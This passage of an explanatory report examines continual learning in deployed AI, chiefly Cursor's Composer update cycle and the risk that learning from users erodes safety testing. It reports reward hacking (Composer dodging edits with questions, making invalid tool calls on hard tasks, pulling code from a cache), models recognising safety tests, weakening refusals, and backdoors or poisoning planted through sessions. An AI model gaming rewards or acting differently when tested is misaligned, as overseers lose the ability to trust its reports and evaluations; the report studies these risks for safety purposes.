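3. The training software adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for abilities that have got worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours. Each update needs a large batch of sessions because the rewards are noisy. A fast cycle helps ensure that those sessions come from the current version of the model. Training on sessions from an earlier version raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

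Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied reply | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These gains are small, but they come from real work, unlike the results of most experiments in earlier sections. Cursor doesn't give the underlying rates or the number of updates that produced the gains. The first measure can also improve when the model has become less useful, because a larger share of its edits will survive if it attempts only safe ones.

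### Reward hacking with real users

Composer at one point learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions instead. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some of the questions would have been useful, but the reward did nothing to limit them, and Composer's rate of editing started to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward. Tab has the same incentive by design, because a suggestion tool should often show nothing, whereas an agent that does nothing has failed at its job.

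The other case involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally threw away any example with an invalid call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. This probably happened because each failure made valid calls on hard tasks slightly less likely, while nothing made invalid calls less likely. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

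Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking riskier for the developer but also more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users complain, so each hack in effect gives the developer a bug report. This is true of hacks that users notice, such as a model asking endless questions. A programmer is much less likely to notice a security flaw in code that runs, and an edit whose flaw goes unnoticed stays in the code and counts as a success.

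A similar problem occurs in simulated training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model, released in May 2026, recovered a deleted part of a program from a leftover cache instead of working it out. Cursor used monitoring agents to find this because there were no users to object.

### Why separate learning for each organisation is harder

Cursor's method depends on having many users who want much the same thing. Nearly every programmer wants edits she can keep, so one reward suits most of them. A shared model can't satisfy customers who want different things. If half of them like long comments and the other half delete them, the rewards largely cancel out. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would remove this conflict but split the data between the versions.

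A small company would have far less data than Cursor for detecting an improvement. Suppose users keep 80 percent of Composer's edits. A relative gain of 2.28 percent would raise this to 81.8 percent, and detecting that difference reliably takes about 7,300 edits from each version. Cursor has enough traffic to collect these easily. A company with 20 programmers who each receive 25 edits a day would need 29 working days, and the shared model could go through nearly 200 five-hour cycles in that time.

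Longer tasks delay feedback further. Users now usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit. If an agent worked for a week before anyone judged the result, a model updated every five hours would have changed about 34 times, and the feedback would apply to a version long out of use. Jackson and colleagues expect such feedback to be rarer but clearer, because the user judges finished work.

A small organisation therefore needs a method that learns more from each session. On-policy self-distillation is a candidate, since it needs only one attempt and compares every token with a better-informed teacher. AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026) reports a talk by Ronak Malde, the founder of Trajectory, a start-up that sells this kind of training and whose early customers include Harvey, Decagon and Rogo. Malde said that training became unstable when models with around 120 billion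 weights made attempts of 50 to 100 tool calls. On a long task, the model's actions drift far from those its teacher would take, and training pushes it back towards them at every step. The trained model ended up filling its work with words such as "wait" and "but". In Kaur and colleagues' work on mathematics problems, the teacher instead suppressed those words.

Trajectory gives less weight to steps where the two disagree strongly. It also filters the information it gives the teacher. If a user can't log in because a token has expired, it advises the teacher to check the logs, so that the model doesn't learn to guess the cause without looking. With these changes, Malde said, the model did better than one trained by reinforcement learning on workplace tasks, but he gave no scores.

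Customers may also refuse to share their sessions, which can contain contracts, unreleased code or medical records. If the developer trains a shared model on them, another customer might be able to extract some of that material. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, by the security company Irregular, reports that in the company's experiments, training that a coding agent started by itself could leave recoverable information in a model's weights and remove the model's refusals. Once a model has learned something from a session, nobody has a reliable way to delete only that from its weights.

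Giving each customer a separate set of weights would solve the sharing problem but take much more computing and storage. A processor has to read the weights from memory to produce each token, and it can use one read for thousands of sessions. Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 uses its hardware well only when more than 2,400 sessions are generating text at once. An organisation with 500 staff would reach this if each of them ran five agents at once. One person with private weights might use computing 100 times less efficiently. Each set of weights would also have to be stored, and a model with 5 trillion weights takes up 10 terabytes at 16 bits per weight.

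Small add-ons avoid most of this cost because customers can share the main weights, but, as Transformer points out, they suit modest changes better than large new skills. Some start-ups are more ambitious. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* introduces Engram, whose founders want to put a team's knowledge directly into the weights, so that the model has as much knowledge of a company as someone who has worked there for several years.

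Patel expects learning from users to tie customers to one supplier, because changing models would be like replacing an experienced employee with a new one who needs training. He thinks labs will offer discounts to companies that allow training on their sessions, and may withhold their best models from those that don't.

### The case for never stopping

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that agents trained by reinforcement learning should keep learning after release in most real settings. Their argument applies to "measurable deployment", where the agent can't reach the best possible behaviour with its size, time and computing, and keeps receiving a reward it can trust. They borrow a definition by which a problem calls for continual learning if the best agents for it never stop learning, and conclude that measurable deployment meets it.

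An agent's environment can change for several reasons. The agent's own actions may change it, as when a recommendation system alters people's tastes. Conditions also shift with the seasons, the market or the law, and the organisation using the agent may change its goals. New situations arise that no finite period of training could have covered. Behdin and colleagues also drop the usual assumption that a learner can return to an earlier state, so their account fits Patel's examples of elections and companies better than the standard theory does.

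Besides Cursor Tab, their main example is the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 began to use a system that continually learns which driver to send to which passenger. Each match moves a driver, which changes the choices available for the next passenger. The system let drivers complete millions more rides a year and raised annual revenue by over $30 million. Some agents don't need to keep learning, such as a draughts program that has solved the game and so can't improve its results.

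Developers already retrain their models from time to time. Behdin and colleagues accept that this is a form of learning, but object that performance declines between rounds and that people have to decide when to retrain. The size of the decline depends on how fast conditions change. If a fixed model loses 0.1 points of performance a day, retraining it every 30 days leaves an average loss of 1.5 points, and retraining it daily leaves 0.05. Updating it after every interaction could recover only that 0.05, although a model may also improve by learning from more experience.

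Cursor's experience is better evidence for frequent learning than for learning without people. Tab and Composer learn in separate rounds, with a release after each, and Cursor's staff had to repair Composer's reward at least twice. The paper's ideal agent, which decides for itself when and how to update, would have kept making broken tool calls.

Their position also leaves out much of the work that matters to Patel. They acknowledge that an agent has nothing to learn from without a reward, and they limit their claim to settings with a reliable one. Clicks and accepted suggestions are plentiful, but a new business makes few sales and a lawyer gets few verdicts. They also admit that learning through context could count as continual learning, and say it is an open question whether a finite context is enough.

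Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, takes a similar view. He and his former student Khurram Javed have started Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, but the methods in the previous section only reduced it.

### How a safety test goes out of date

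Safety tests before release are run on one fixed set of weights. If those weights change during use, people are no longer using the model that was tested. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the group that published Ord's essay, illustrates this problem with an imaginary coding assistant. In testing, the assistant refuses to write malware, and the developer then releases it and lets it learn from users.

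Over six months, a model updated from its users may learn about attacks from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. Its refusals may also weaken. Users often push back when a model refuses, and most of them have a legitimate purpose. If the developer rewards the model for satisfying users, it will learn to give way when they insist. The reward can't correct this by itself, because a criminal who gets working malware is also satisfied. The model might also learn to recognise safety tests by their formal, systematic style and behave more cautiously in them than elsewhere.

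Oxford AIGI offers these as scenarios and doesn't report an experiment. They are plausible because the same weights hold a model's skills and its safety training, so forgetting can damage refusals as well as older skills. Chan makes the same general point in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a 2026 conference talk, saying that many methods of testing and alignment assume a single unchanging model. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi also warned at Davos in January that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning.

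Cursor's practice is less alarming than continuous change, because each version stays fixed for a few hours and is tested before users get it. But Jackson and colleagues describe those tests as a check for regressions and name only a coding benchmark. A model can become more willing to write malware without scoring any lower on a coding benchmark.

### What experiments have found

Researchers have mostly measured how a single round of further training affects safety. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites earlier findings that training on as few as ten hostile examples can compromise a model's safety training, and that training on ordinary instruction datasets can weaken it by accident. Part of the reason, according to *SafeAnchor* (2026), is that safety training most strongly affects the first few tokens of an answer, where a refusal usually begins,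 so a fairly small change can undo it. The paper argues that the damage builds up when a model adapts to one field after another, and that earlier defences were designed for a single round.

A model can also pass every test and still become unsafe after a single update, so questioning it beforehand can't guarantee how it will behave afterwards. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes models trained to seem safe until someone updates them on harmless data. One, a version of Llama with 3 billion weights, became much less safe after the update and remained so through hundreds of further steps. The researchers built this weakness in on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would arise by accident.

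Learning from users also lets outsiders influence the model's weights. An attacker could use crafted sessions to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Patel asks how a developer could prevent this in a model that pools lessons from all its users, and says he knows of little research on keeping a constantly updated model safe. Screening the data is not enough on its own, because Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. A developer also can't rely on honest users' data to dilute an attacker's, since Clarke and colleagues found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026) that adding clean data can sometimes make poisoned data more effective.

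There is still no public record of how a commercial model's refusals change over months of updates from real users. Cursor could measure this by running the same safety test on every version it has released.

### What the safeguards cost

Developers have several ways to limit these risks, and most of them slow learning down.

| Safeguard | Cost to learning | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Try each version on a few users first | Delays every update | A short trial misses rare or delayed harm |
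| Repeat the safety tests before each release | Thorough tests take longer than five hours | The model may learn to recognise the tests |
| Return to an earlier version | Loses everything learned since | Somebody has to notice the fault |
| Exclude some data or freeze some weights | The model can't learn the excluded material | Harmful data may pass the screen |
| Mix old safety examples into new training | Uses part of each update on old material | Protects mainly what the examples cover |

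If every version spent a day with 1 percent of users before general release, a five-hour cycle would take 29 hours, and the number of updates would fall from about 34 a week to six. Cursor could keep updating the trial version during that day, but with only 1 percent of the usual data.

A developer can run a few hundred automatic questions on each version, but a thorough test of whether it would help someone make biological weapons takes experts much longer. Patel suggests monthly or quarterly inspections instead of a single examination before release. If a new version came out every five hours, a monthly inspection would examine one version in 144. Oxford AIGI proposes limiting how far a model may move from the version testers examined, and testing it again whenever it exceeds that limit.

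Such a limit should apply to the total change since the last full examination. Suppose a model refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests and each update lowers that rate by 0.2 percentage points. A test with 500 requests can't reliably detect such a small drop, so each version would look as safe as the one before. But after a week of updates every five hours, the rate would be down to about 92 percent, and comparing the model with the original would easily reveal the difference.

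Even that comparison can miss a backdoor. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section is a natural way to measure the distance between two versions. But if a backdoor changes the model's behaviour completely on one request in a million, with a divergence of 10 on that request, the average divergence rises by only 0.00001. Oxford AIGI hopes that researchers will learn to monitor the internal mechanisms behind refusals and check that these mechanisms are intact after each batch of updates, but current methods for studying them assume a model that doesn't change.

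Rollback is the easiest safeguard, provided that the developer keeps old versions and a log of what went into each update. Behdin and colleagues recommend keeping a fallback ready in case a learning agent behaves unexpectedly, and using Lyft's method of alternating between the old and new systems to compare their effects. If a fault appears suddenly, the developer may lose only a day of learning by returning to the previous day's weights. If refusals have weakened over three months, the developer has to discard most of what the model learned in that time or try to repair the current model.

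*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines replay, the remedy in the last row of the table. The study uses public models and standard benchmarks, so it can't show how well replay would work against the mix of material that real users supply.

A developer could also keep recent lessons in notes, which staff can read and delete, and train them into the weights only in releases that pass full tests. The model could then learn as fast as notes allow, but the limits described earlier would still apply to lessons that are hard to put into words.

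Competition pushes laboratories to shorten all these delays. Patel points out that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it in June. If models learned mainly from use, that gap would mean four months of lost experience, and a rival with a weaker model could catch up by releasing sooner. Time spent on testing would set a laboratory back more than it does now, and the tests would also be harder to do well.

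### The state of deployment in December 2026

No leading laboratory appears to have released a general-purpose model whose weights change continually as people use it. In August, Patel still described such models as a future development. Malde calls current practice "pseudo-continual", because data arrives all the time but the developer trains in separate batches and then uploads a new model. He says a complete solution is still far away.

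Anthropic's public work has taken a different approach. In *The components of agent memory* (November 2026), the company describes how Claude can learn from experience by "dreaming", in which it reviews its records, corrects mistakes and reorganises its notes between sessions. Unlike the dreaming that Patel imagines, this doesn't change the weights. *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's definition of agent memory expressly excludes weight changes. In one of the company's experiments, an agent that wrote 413 notes did worse than one that wrote nine.

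Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way". The forecast is open to interpretation because "satisfying" has no agreed test. If notes and long contexts count as continual learning, there has been real progress, and GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games are the best evidence of it. If the forecast means that a widely used model keeps improving through changes to its weights, it had not come true by early December.

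Composer comes closest, but it doesn't meet the standard that Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, described to Transformer. Liu would expect a system to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and learn without losing older knowledge. At Cursor, engineers choose which signals to collect and what to reward. The published gains are for Composer 1.5. The announcement of Composer 2.5 describes feedback given as written hints and more simulated tasks, but doesn't mention the five-hour cycle.
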